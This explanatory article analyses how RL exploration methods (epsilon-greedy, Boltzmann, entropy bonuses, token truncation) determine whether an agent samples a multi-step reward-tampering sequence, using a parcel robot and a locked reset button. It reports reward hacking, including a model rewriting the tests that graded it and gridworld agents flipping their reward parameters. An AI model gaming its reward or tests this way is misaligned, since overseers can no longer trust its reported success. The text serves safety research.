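# Random exploration and the chance of finding a multi-step way to tamper with reward

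## Reinforcement learning, exploration and reward tampering

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which its designers set up to be high when things go the way they want. This repeats, often millions of times, while a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the rewards. Developers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and they now also use it on language models that have already learned to predict text.

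An old worry about reinforcement learning is that an agent will tamper with whatever computes its reward, since it could then get a high score without doing its task. But the learning algorithm uses only rewards the agent has actually received, so the agent has to tamper once, by luck or by some other route, before training can teach it to tamper. This will probably happen early if one action is enough, but researchers disagree about whether it will happen at all if tampering takes several actions in the right order with no reward along the way.

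A robot that sorts parcels might have ten possible actions at each step, such as gripping a parcel, turning, or letting go over a bin. A sensor adds one to a counter whenever a parcel drops into a bin, and the robot's reward is the increase in the counter. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, which here is a shift. People who train language models usually call this a "rollout". The robot's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters.

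A reinforcement learning agent isn't told which action was right. If it always took the action it currently rated best, it would keep repeating the first thing that worked, so training methods make it explore by sometimes taking a different action. The simplest method picks that action at random. Exploration finds some rewards much more easily than others. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the hard case as "sparse reward", where almost every action in almost every situation gives zero reward and the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches some unknown goal. The reward from tampering that takes many steps is sparse in the same way, but designers don't want the agent to find it.

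### Two ways to learn from a reward

Value-based methods estimate what actions are worth. The agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for the total future reward it expects after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and it mostly picks the action with the highest number. In Q-learning, the standard example, each step changes one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

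Here $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the situation it is now in, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less. The estimate moves towards the sum of that reward and the discounted highest estimate available from the new situation.

Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. All estimates start at zero, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. In the first episode the agent moves back and forth, and every update is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$ until it happens to leave by the bottom exit, when the estimate for that last move jumps to 1. In the second episode the estimate for the move before it rises to 0.9, and in the third the estimate for the move before that rises to 0.81. The reward spreads backwards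 one square per episode, but only once the agent has left by the bottom exit for the first time.

Policy-gradient methods can skip the estimates and adjust the probabilities directly, making rewarded behaviour more likely. In a version common for language models, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and the algorithm changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R(y_i)-\bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

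where $y_i$ is one attempt, $R(y_i)$ its reward, $\bar R$ the group's average reward, and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ the probability that the policy gives to that attempt. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make attempt $y_i$ more likely. The bracket in front of it decides how far to go, and which way: attempts that beat the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

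### Rewards the agent never receives

Both formulas use only rewards for behaviour that occurred. The $r$ in Q-learning is a reward the agent received, and each $R(y_i)$ belongs to an attempt the policy produced. If the reward function assigns a million points to some other episode, that value does not enter either formula until the agent samples the episode. *MInTRL* (2026), a paper on adding corrected attempts to the training data, says that with a limited number of rollouts, training proceeds as though the reward function covered only the outcomes the policy visibly produces. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning as a local procedure that changes behaviour in the situations the current model actually gets into.

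Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, observed this on a small puzzle. They gave a language model a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a particular tip. The initial model never found one. Every attempt scored 0, so the group average and every bracket in the formula above were also 0, and the parameters did not change. After training with three methods that other researchers had designed for scarce rewards, including one that encourages more varied attempts, the model still solved none of the test problems.

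Even a large loophole can have no effect if exploration rarely finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a second language model as the judge of its answers. In their audit, the judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of the problems. But in a control run with that judge, only 5 of the model's 76,800 responses were of the exploitable kinds, and no exploit became common. To study exploitation at all, the researchers first had to fine-tune the model on examples of the degenerate answers.

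A policy can still move towards a reward it has not received. The same parameters produce all of the agent's behaviour, so a change caused by one reward can alter what the agent does elsewhere. Prakash and Buvanesh also showed this. When they mixed in an equal share of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones with no change to the algorithm. A model they trained only on the small graphs solved around 65% of the large ones, although it had never received a reward on them.

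The transfer depended on what the easier task taught. On graphs with only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. On graphs with very short branches, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections, which did not transfer either. So a reward that the agent has never received does not itself change the policy, but training on other rewards may make the policy more or less likely to obtain it, depending on how much the behaviours have in common.

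### Tampering with a reward and exploiting a bad one

Reward hacking is the broad term for getting high reward without doing what the designers intended. Much of it involves no interference with the reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, cite the example of an agent that was meant to stack blocks and whose reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face. An agent can collect that reward by flipping the block over. The reward function worked as written, but its designers had specified it incorrectly.

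In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use "reward tampering" only for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, explicitly excluding the "gaming" of a reward function. The reward process includes the code that turns information about the world into a number, the code's input data, and any procedure people use to correct it. An agent can tamper with the code or the data.

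Their running example is a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The board holds rocks and diamonds, and the agent can push either into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. In the plain version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The version with tampering puts the reward function on the board as well:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

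Each $\Theta$ is a parameter that switches between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent stands on its tile. The parameters start out wrong, so that rocks give reward and diamonds do not. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values. The designers rely on the agent to visit the user's tile and avoid the parameter tiles, but an agent that maximizes the reward it observes does neither. According to Everitt and colleagues, the best policy for such an agent is to set both parameters to $+1$ and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

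The movement rules treat the parameter tiles like any other squares. Stepping on one counts as tampering only because the designers regard those squares as the reward function and have assumptions about how the agent will treat them. Everitt and colleagues say that without such an interpretation, there is no fact about whether an agent in a standard reinforcement learning problem has tampered. The line is blurry in practice too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment has a glitch or omission, but acknowledges that the two overlap because rewards and environment together specify the task. Other cases are clear enough. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model in training that could not get enough reward by solving its problems and switched to rewriting the tests that graded it, which brought the same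 reward with less effort. This is tampering because the tests computed the reward.

Ordinary agents do learn to tamper with reward in small gridworlds. Opryshko and colleagues used a version of the rocks and diamonds gridworld from Everitt and colleagues in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from $-1$ to $+10$, and a standard value-based learner with random exploration learned to exploit the switch. They remark that undirected exploration finds the hacks in their gridworlds quickly, but they expected it to be less effective in their simulated robot tasks. In one of these tasks, a hidden button gives a single bonus of 50 after a robot arm has stayed within a small region for 15 consecutive frames, which is unlikely to happen through random movement. The unprotected learners still came to exploit the bonuses in the robot tasks, presumably because an arm no longer moves randomly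 once it has begun to learn.

### The robot and the locked cabinet

Suppose the parcel robot's counter is in a locked cabinet, along with a reset button that technicians use for testing. The button sets the counter far higher than a shift of sorting could. To press it, the robot must take five actions in order: leave the station, take the key, unlock the cabinet, open the door and press the button. Only the last action earns any reward. This is tampering in the strict sense because the robot changes the record that determines its reward. If it repeatedly dropped the same parcel into a bin, it would be exploiting a badly designed reward without tampering with the counter.

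Getting most of the way to the button doesn't teach the robot to return to the cabinet. Suppose the robot works eight shifts between updates. It sorts 100 parcels in each of seven shifts. In the other, it leaves its station, opens the cabinet door, comes back without pressing the button and sorts only 60. The average is 95, so a policy-gradient update weights that shift by $60 - 95 = -35$ and makes everything the robot did in it less likely, including leaving the station. Although the robot was one action away from pressing the button, the update is the same as if the cabinet had been empty.

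Whether the robot learns to tamper therefore depends first on $p$, the probability that a single episode contains the whole sequence, and $N$, the number of episodes in training. With ten actions per step there are 100,000 possible strings of five actions, and only one runs straight from the station to the button. But the policy does not produce all strings with equal probability, so $p$ may be far above or far below one in 100,000. If $p$ stayed fixed, the expected number of successful break-ins would be $N \times p$. In a real run $p$ changes because every update changes the policy. Lyu and colleagues use nearly the same product, which they call exposure, for their mathematics model. They multiply the number of samples per training step by the rate at which the policy produces an exploit and the rate at which the judge accepts it. The robot's counter accepts every press of the button, so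 for the robot the last factor is 1.

Some researchers expect that an agent will never sample a long tampering sequence, because ordinary rewards teach it to do other things at each step, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of many small probabilities. Others answer that training runs are enormous, and that with enough attempts an agent will almost certainly sample any sequence whose probability stays above some fixed level. Still others think that multiplying the steps' probabilities is the wrong calculation for a language model that has read about keys, cabinets and cheating, because such a model does not choose each action independently at random and may carry out the whole sequence as a single plan.

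## How much probability each exploration method gives to an action

The parcel robot has to leave its station before it can press the button. Once it has learned to sort parcels, it will rate leaving below its usual actions, so how often it leaves depends on how it explores. Epsilon-greedy exploration gives every lower-rated action the same probability, however bad the action looks. Boltzmann exploration and entropy regularization give less probability to actions that look worse, so the probability of leaving can be anywhere from a few percent to too small to matter in any training run.

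### Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration

An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it draws one of its $A$ actions uniformly at random. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, write the rule essentially as

$$\pi(a\mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a_{\text{best}}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{A}$$

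where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for the best action and 0 for the rest. With ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent makes a random draw on one step in ten, and one draw in ten lands on any particular action. So each action other than the best has probability 0.01, and the best has 0.91. The estimates matter only for determining which action is best. An action that looks slightly worse than the favourite and one that looks disastrous both get 0.01.

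Boltzmann exploration, which researchers also call softmax, uses the estimates themselves:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ has the same units as the reward and sets how big a difference in value has to be before it matters. At the extremes, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains, a temperature of zero makes the agent always take the best-looking action, and a very high temperature makes it choose almost uniformly. Only the gaps between estimates count. If one action is the favourite and the other nine all sit $g$ temperatures below it, each of the nine has probability

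$$\frac{e^{-g}}{1 + 9e^{-g}}$$

At $g = 5$ this is $0.0067/1.061$, or about 0.0064. Doubling the gap makes each of the nine about 140 times less likely.

| Gap below the favourite, in temperatures | Epsilon-greedy ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) | Boltzmann | Expected Boltzmann tries in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.061 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0064 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.000045 | 45 |
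| 20 | 0.01 | 0.000000002 | 0.002 |

The epsilon-greedy agent tries each of these actions about 10,000 times in a million steps. The two methods give an action the same probability when the value gap is about 4.5 times the temperature.

The choice of temperature can therefore affect an action's probability more than anything else about the agent. The robot in the earlier example sorted 60 parcels in the shift when it left its station and 100 in the others. Suppose it estimates the value of leaving as 40 below that of its favourite action, and the values of its other eight actions as equally low. At a temperature of 10, the gap is four times the temperature, and leaving has a probability of about 0.016. At a temperature of 1, the gap is 40 times the temperature, and the probability is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

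Boltzmann exploration guarantees each action a minimum probability only if the action values are bounded. Dann and colleagues keep all values between 0 and 1 and write $\beta$ for one over the temperature. Two values can then differ by at most 1, so each of the $A$ actions has a probability of at least $e^{-\beta}/A$. Their worst-case bound for Boltzmann exploration replaces $\varepsilon$ in the epsilon-greedy bound with $e^{-\beta}$. With $\beta = 10$ and ten actions, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.0000045.

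### Entropy regularization and soft values

Entropy regularization changes what the agent tries to maximize. The entropy of a policy in some situation, $\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures how spread out its choices are. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ if it takes ten actions equally often. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the objective as

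$$\max_\pi \; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\,\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. People call $\alpha$ a temperature too, because it plays the same role in the solution.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy for a single choice, and the argument is short. Let $Q(a)$ be the known value of each action, and define

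$$V = \alpha \log \sum_b \exp(Q(b)/\alpha), \qquad \pi^*(a) = \exp\!\big((Q(a)-V)/\alpha\big)$$

The constant $V$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = V + \alpha\log\pi^*(a)$, and putting this into the objective gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a) \;=\; V - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, and its value is $V$.

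For one isolated choice, this is just Boltzmann exploration. The two methods differ once choices follow one another, because the value of an action now includes the $V$ of the situation it leads to:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big]$$

These are called soft values. Because $V_{\text{soft}}$ includes the entropy bonus, an action gains value if it leads somewhere the agent can act randomly without losing much reward. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that Boltzmann exploration adds randomness only at the current step and doesn't steer the agent towards states where it will act more randomly later.

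*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where entropy regularization reverses the agent's preference. An agent starts at the first of ten positions in a row. At each position it can go on, or it can stop and collect a reward. The reward for stopping is 0.9 at the first position and falls by 0.1 with each move. Going on from the last position gives a reward of 0.5. The most rewarding plan is to stop at once. With temperature $\alpha = 1$, however, going on from the first position has a soft value of about 2.74, because it keeps many later choices open, while stopping is still worth 0.9. The optimal entropy-regularized policy therefore goes on 86% of the time. A Boltzmann agent with accurate ordinary values and the same temperature goes on only 48% of the time.

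When the researchers put a reward of 1 at the far end instead, a planner using soft values found it quickly, but UCT, a standard planning algorithm, kept recommending the immediate reward of 0.9. With a low temperature, the entropy-based planner often didn't explore enough either.

The parcel robot earns a bonus of about $2.3\alpha$ per step if it wanders, choosing among ten actions with equal probability. Sorting requires particular actions, so it earns almost no bonus. If sorting earns less than $2.3\alpha$ in reward per step, the optimal policy is to wander. Wandering takes the robot away from its station far more often than Boltzmann exploration would, but doesn't direct it towards the cabinet.

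The formula for the optimal policy uses the true rewards, so it can overstate how likely an agent is to take an action whose reward it hasn't found. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the agent has ten actions. One pays 5, eight pay 0, and the last pays 12, but the agent has never tried the last one and estimates its reward at 0. The optimal policy takes the last action with probability 0.999. The agent's actual policy, which uses its current estimates, takes it with probability 0.0064, the same as for each action that pays 0. Schulman and colleagues make the general point that the formula gives the optimal policy when the rewards are known, whereas the agent has to learn them by sampling.

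Two common practices also affect the probabilities. Many policy-gradient programs add only the current step's entropy to the objective. Schulman and colleagues note that this leaves out an action's effect on later randomness. These programs therefore lack the preference for open-ended situations that soft values create. Language-model developers often penalize distance from a reference policy, usually the model they started with, instead of rewarding entropy. The optimal policy is then $\bar\pi(a)\exp((Q(a)-V)/\alpha)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the reference policy and $V$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model takes an action one time in a million and the action's value equals $V$, the probability stays at one in a million. Ordinary entropy regularization is the special case where $\bar\pi$ is uniform.

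### How the probabilities move during training

Designers usually want an agent to explore less as it improves. Technion's *Efficient Exploration*, a set of lecture notes, describes epsilon-greedy schedules that set $\varepsilon = c/n$, where $n$ counts the agent's visits to the current situation and $c$ is a constant below 1. In a situation the agent visits forever, it tries every action infinitely often, while its probability of choosing the action it rates best approaches 1. The guarantee of infinitely many tries means little for a run of realistic length. With $c = 0.5$ and ten actions, an action the agent never rates best has probability 0.00005 on the thousandth visit. Over the first million visits, the agent tries that action 0.7 times on average, compared with 10,000 times if $\varepsilon$ is fixed at 0.1.

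The matching schedule for Boltzmann exploration lowers the temperature to $C/\log n$, where $C$ is at least the largest gap between estimates. The action with the lowest estimate is then at least $1/n$ times as likely as the action with the highest.

In language-model training, exploration usually falls without anyone scheduling it. The model's actions are tokens, the short pieces of text it produces one at a time. It chooses them with the Boltzmann formula, using the network's scores, called logits, in place of $Q/T$. Training widens the gaps between logits, which has the same effect as lowering $T$. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus, and the entropy fell to near zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy came in the first 200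 of 2,400 training steps.

A logged run in *What Broke & Why* (2026) shows a smaller fall in average entropy, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, in a model trained to use search. As a rough illustration, if these figures are in natural-log units, and a single step has one favourite and nine equally unlikely alternatives, the probability of each alternative falls from about 0.0031 to about 0.0010. Individual tokens can differ greatly from the average. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that between 68% and 85% of the tokens in its training runs had a probability above 0.99, which left less than 1% for all the alternatives together.

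Entropy falls because training mostly rewards actions the model was already likely to take. Cui and colleagues and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) both show mathematically that the change in entropy depends on how an action's probability correlates with its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. Training sharpens the policy when it raises the probability of an already likely action, and spreads it out when the action was rare. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that this collapse doesn't depend on a particular algorithm.

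According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. An agent's choices may also lose less of their randomness in situations it rarely reaches, such as standing at an open cabinet, but the paper compared prompts rather than steps within an episode.

Developers also work against the loss of entropy, so an action that has become unlikely can become more likely again. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, stops raising an action's probability in an update once it exceeds 1.2 times the old value, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times. An action with probability 0.01 can reach about 0.012 before this "clipping" applies. A variant called DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, and Petrenko and colleagues found that this kept entropy stable. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes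 a training method that waits until entropy has fallen for a while and reward has stopped improving, then returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with a stronger entropy bonus. Losing entropy is a concern partly because a modest loss per action can mean a much larger loss over a whole episode, where the probabilities multiply.

### When the probability is exactly zero

Running more episodes can make up for a tiny probability of taking an action, but not for a probability of zero. The Boltzmann formula gives every action a positive probability at any positive temperature, because an exponential is always positive. If $\varepsilon$ or the temperature is set to zero, the agent takes only the action it rates best, so every other action has a probability of zero.

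Language-model developers often deliberately set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. It was designed to remove the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually unlikely but together come up often enough to spoil a text. In the ten-action example with gaps of ten temperatures, the favourite has a probability of 0.9996, so top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the favourite and lowers the probability of each of the other nine actions from 0.000045 to zero.

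Other rules remove unlikely tokens by different criteria. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists min-p sampling, which drops tokens below some fraction of the top token's probability, and $\varepsilon$-sampling, which drops tokens below a fixed probability. Despite the similar name, $\varepsilon$-sampling is unrelated to epsilon-greedy exploration, which gives every action some probability instead of removing the unlikely ones. A developer can also ban tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, as *FlashSampling* (2026) describes.

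Truncation has little effect on a model's typical output. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) reports that the top tokens typically hold more than 99% of the probability. But all of a rare tampering action's probability may lie in the remaining 1%. An action such as editing a file takes several tokens, and if truncation removes any one of them, the model cannot write the action that way.

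Some developers truncate during training as well as in use. Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard programming problems, either with all tokens available or with only the top 10 or 20. After 150 million generated tokens, they estimated success rates of 18.3% with all tokens, 21.5% with the top 10 and 23.4% with the top 20. They did only three runs of each kind and the results varied a lot, but the results give developers a reason unrelated to safety to exclude low-probability tokens.

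These zeros aren't necessarily permanent. Li and colleagues truncated only the sampling, so the model still assigned a probability to every token. Training on other tokens can change the logits and bring an excluded token back into the top 20. Their main schedule also raised the cutoff from 10 to 20 and then removed it.

Rounding can accidentally set a probability to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-g}$ rounds to zero once the gap passes about 104 temperatures, and in the 16-bit format FP16 it does so at about 17. Petrenko and colleagues studied a different effect in another 16-bit format, bfloat16. Rounding the logarithms of the probabilities made the measured ratio of new to old probability too high on average, so clipping stopped the increase in a rewarded action's probability too early. This leaves a rare action's probability above zero but makes it harder to raise. Using full precision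 for the model's outputs fixes the problem.

### An action that looks harmful at first

With a fixed $\varepsilon$, an epsilon-greedy agent keeps trying an action even after repeated bad results. If the robot has left its station a thousand times and lost parcels every time, it still leaves with probability 0.01. A Boltzmann agent tries an action less often after bad results lower its estimate of the action's value, so it collects less evidence that could correct the estimate.

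*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 2017) shows that this can make an agent abandon a good action forever. In its example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 slightly more than half the time and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. Suppose the better machine pays nothing on its first few tries, and the agent cools quickly, with a temperature of $1/(4\log t)$ in round $t$. It then tries that machine again in round $t$ with probability $1/(1+t^2)$. This probability shrinks so fast that, if the machine has paid nothing by round 10, the agent has less than a 10% chance of ever trying it again. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would keep trying it in at least 5% of rounds and would eventually discover its mistake.

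Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the problem to the Boltzmann formula, which does not account for how uncertain each estimate is. Their remedy is to add more randomness to the scores of actions the agent has rarely tried. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) notes that language-model training with groups of attempts makes no such adjustment. Designers can also have the agent choose uniformly at random some of the time. Painter and colleagues do this in their planner, where the share of uniform choices shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of visits, so every action keeps a minimum probability like the one in epsilon-greedy exploration.

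Entropy regularization slows the decline but doesn't stop it. When an action leads to below-average reward, the policy-gradient update makes it less likely, and the entropy bonus pushes the other way. For a policy that uses the Boltzmann formula, the bonus's push on an action's logit is $\alpha\,\pi(a)\,(-\log\pi(a) - \mathcal{H})$, which becomes very small as $\pi(a)$ does. An action whose probability has fallen to one in a hundred million gets a push about 5,000 times smaller than an action at one in ten thousand, so the bonus is better at keeping an action available than at restoring one that has become very rare.

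Exploration also works more easily in the slot-machine example than it would for tampering. A few more tries would have corrected the slot-machine agent's wrong estimate. The robot's low estimate for leaving its station is accurate as long as it never presses the button, so trips that end early, like the one to the open cabinet, only confirm it.

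## The view that long tampering sequences will not be sampled

According to textbook convergence theorems, a method such as Q-learning will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. For the parcel robot, that policy is to break into the cabinet and press the reset button. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that these theorems don't apply to real agents, because they assume an agent that tries everything. A real agent doesn't try everything, so it may never find out that tampering earns more reward.

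Turner's example was a drug that would be extremely rewarding to take but is on the other side of the world. As in the corridor example, the drug's value would spread back over many updates to wherever the agent is now, and the agent would set off to get it, but only if the updates covered every step of the journey. The convergence results in Technion's lecture notes require the agent to sample every action in every state infinitely often, and one of the results also requires that it can get from any state to any other. A robot that has driven off a loading dock fails this second condition because it cannot get back to its station. Turner pointed out that an agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so real agents will not explore like that. They therefore need not explore tampering either.

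Until an agent tampers with its reward, the rewards it receives strengthen other behaviour. Turner described a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to it, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. The robot may learn that the button produces the reward, but training has never strengthened a decision to press it. Turner made this argument about policy-gradient methods and later qualified it for language models trained on text before reinforcement learning.

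One objection is that the agent might hit the button by accident early on, while still exploring, and training would then make it do so again. Turner proposed keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it would do, which he compared to keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand addiction. After that, he expected the agent to avoid the button by choice, because an agent that cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons instead.

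That last step is a prediction about what a capable agent will want, and Turner supported it by analogy with people, who mostly avoid drugs they know would be rewarding. In the meantime, the button can be kept in a locked cabinet. The robot could still press it, but would have to take five actions in the right order instead of one.

### Multiplying the steps

Call the actions in the tampering sequence $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and let $s_i$ be the situation the robot is in after the first $i-1$ of them. If every action has its intended effect, the probability that the robot carries out the whole sequence from a given starting point is

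$$P = \pi(a_1\mid s_1)\times\pi(a_2\mid s_2)\times\cdots\times\pi(a_k\mid s_k)$$

Suppose the robot can set out for the cabinet only once per shift, and at every step it rates some other action above the one it needs. Under epsilon-greedy exploration with ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the needed action at each step with probability $0.1/10 = 0.01$. The probability that it takes all five needed actions in sequence is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion.

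The table gives the odds for shorter and longer sequences. The Boltzmann columns again assume one favourite and nine equally low alternatives.

| Steps in the sequence | Epsilon-greedy ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) | Boltzmann, gap of 2 temperatures | Boltzmann, gap of 5 | Boltzmann, gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 157 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 11 trillion |
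| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 97 billion | 1 in $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 10 | 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 1 in $9 \times 10^{21}$ | 1 in $3 \times 10^{43}$ |

A robot that chose among its ten actions with equal probability would press the button once in 100,000 attempts. The trained epsilon-greedy robot is 100,000 times less likely to press it, although nobody has trained it to stay away from the cabinet. It has only learned to prefer other actions at each step, which cuts the probability of each required action from 0.1 to 0.01.

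Small changes in exploration also compound with each step. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes a five-step sequence 32 times less likely and a ten-step sequence 1,024 times less likely. In the illustration based on the search model's falling entropy, the probability of each unlikely alternative fell about threefold during training, which makes a sequence of five such steps more than 200 times less likely. If designers reduce exploration as the agent improves, most of the chance of finding a long sequence comes early in training.

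### Why the waiting time is exponential

The standard proof that random exploration can take exponentially long uses a chain of states much like the route to the cabinet. Technion's lecture notes give a version that goes back to Whitehead (1992). The states run from 0 to $N$, and the agent starts at 0. One action moves it forward by one state and the other sends it back to 0. The agent gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching state $N$ and no reward otherwise.

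The agent's estimates all start at zero and, as in the corridor example, stay there until it first reaches the reward, so it learns nothing from failed attempts. Suppose it breaks ties by going back and chooses an action at random with probability $2\varepsilon$. Half of those random choices are the forward action, so the agent moves forward with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step.

An attempt begins at state 0 and succeeds only if the agent moves forward $N$ times in a row, which has probability

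$$q = \varepsilon^N$$

Since the agent learns nothing from a failure, $q$ is the same for every attempt. The probability that the first success comes on attempt $m$ is $(1-q)^{m-1}q$, and the expected number of attempts is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} m\,(1-q)^{m-1}q = \frac{1}{q} = \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^N$$

The proof also limits how likely an early success is. To reach state $N$ within $t$ steps, the agent must begin a successful run at one of at most $t$ moments. A run beginning at any particular moment succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon^N$, so

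$$P(\text{success within } t \text{ steps}) \le t\,\varepsilon^N$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 5$, the expected wait is ten billion attempts, the same as for the robot, and the chance of success within a million steps is at most one in 10,000. The same bound applies to a robot that can set out for the cabinet at any time. In a shift of 1,000 steps, the chance of a break-in is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single attempt, or one in ten million.

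The assumption about ties makes the problem harder than it has to be. An agent that broke ties at random would move forward half the time and need about $2^N$ attempts, which is far fewer but still doubles with every state added to the chain.

Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this kind of chain a key-lock and allows any number of actions, of which only one moves the agent forward. With $A$ actions and $S$ states, the number of exploratory actions an agent needs can grow as $A^S$ if it explores by choosing at random some of the time. Other algorithms use a record of what they have already tried to decide where to explore. For one of these, Delayed Q-learning, the number grows only as $S \times A$, apart from logarithmic factors and a dependence on how good the final policy has to be. For ten actions and five states, $A^S$ is 100,000 and $S \times A$ is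 50. The randomly exploring agent therefore takes so long because it ignores what it has already tried, not because the task itself is hard.

### Deep Sea

After a wrong action in the key-lock chain, the agent loses only its progress. When the parcel robot leaves its station, it also loses parcels, so ordinary rewards push it away from the cabinet. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses an example with this kind of penalty, which other researchers have since turned into a standard test called Deep Sea.

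The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At every step it drops one row and moves either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth $-1$, and the agent opens it only by moving right all $N$ times. Each move to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, for a total of $-0.01$ over the whole trip. The agent doesn't initially know which of its two actions moves it right in each square, and learning this in one square doesn't help it in the next.

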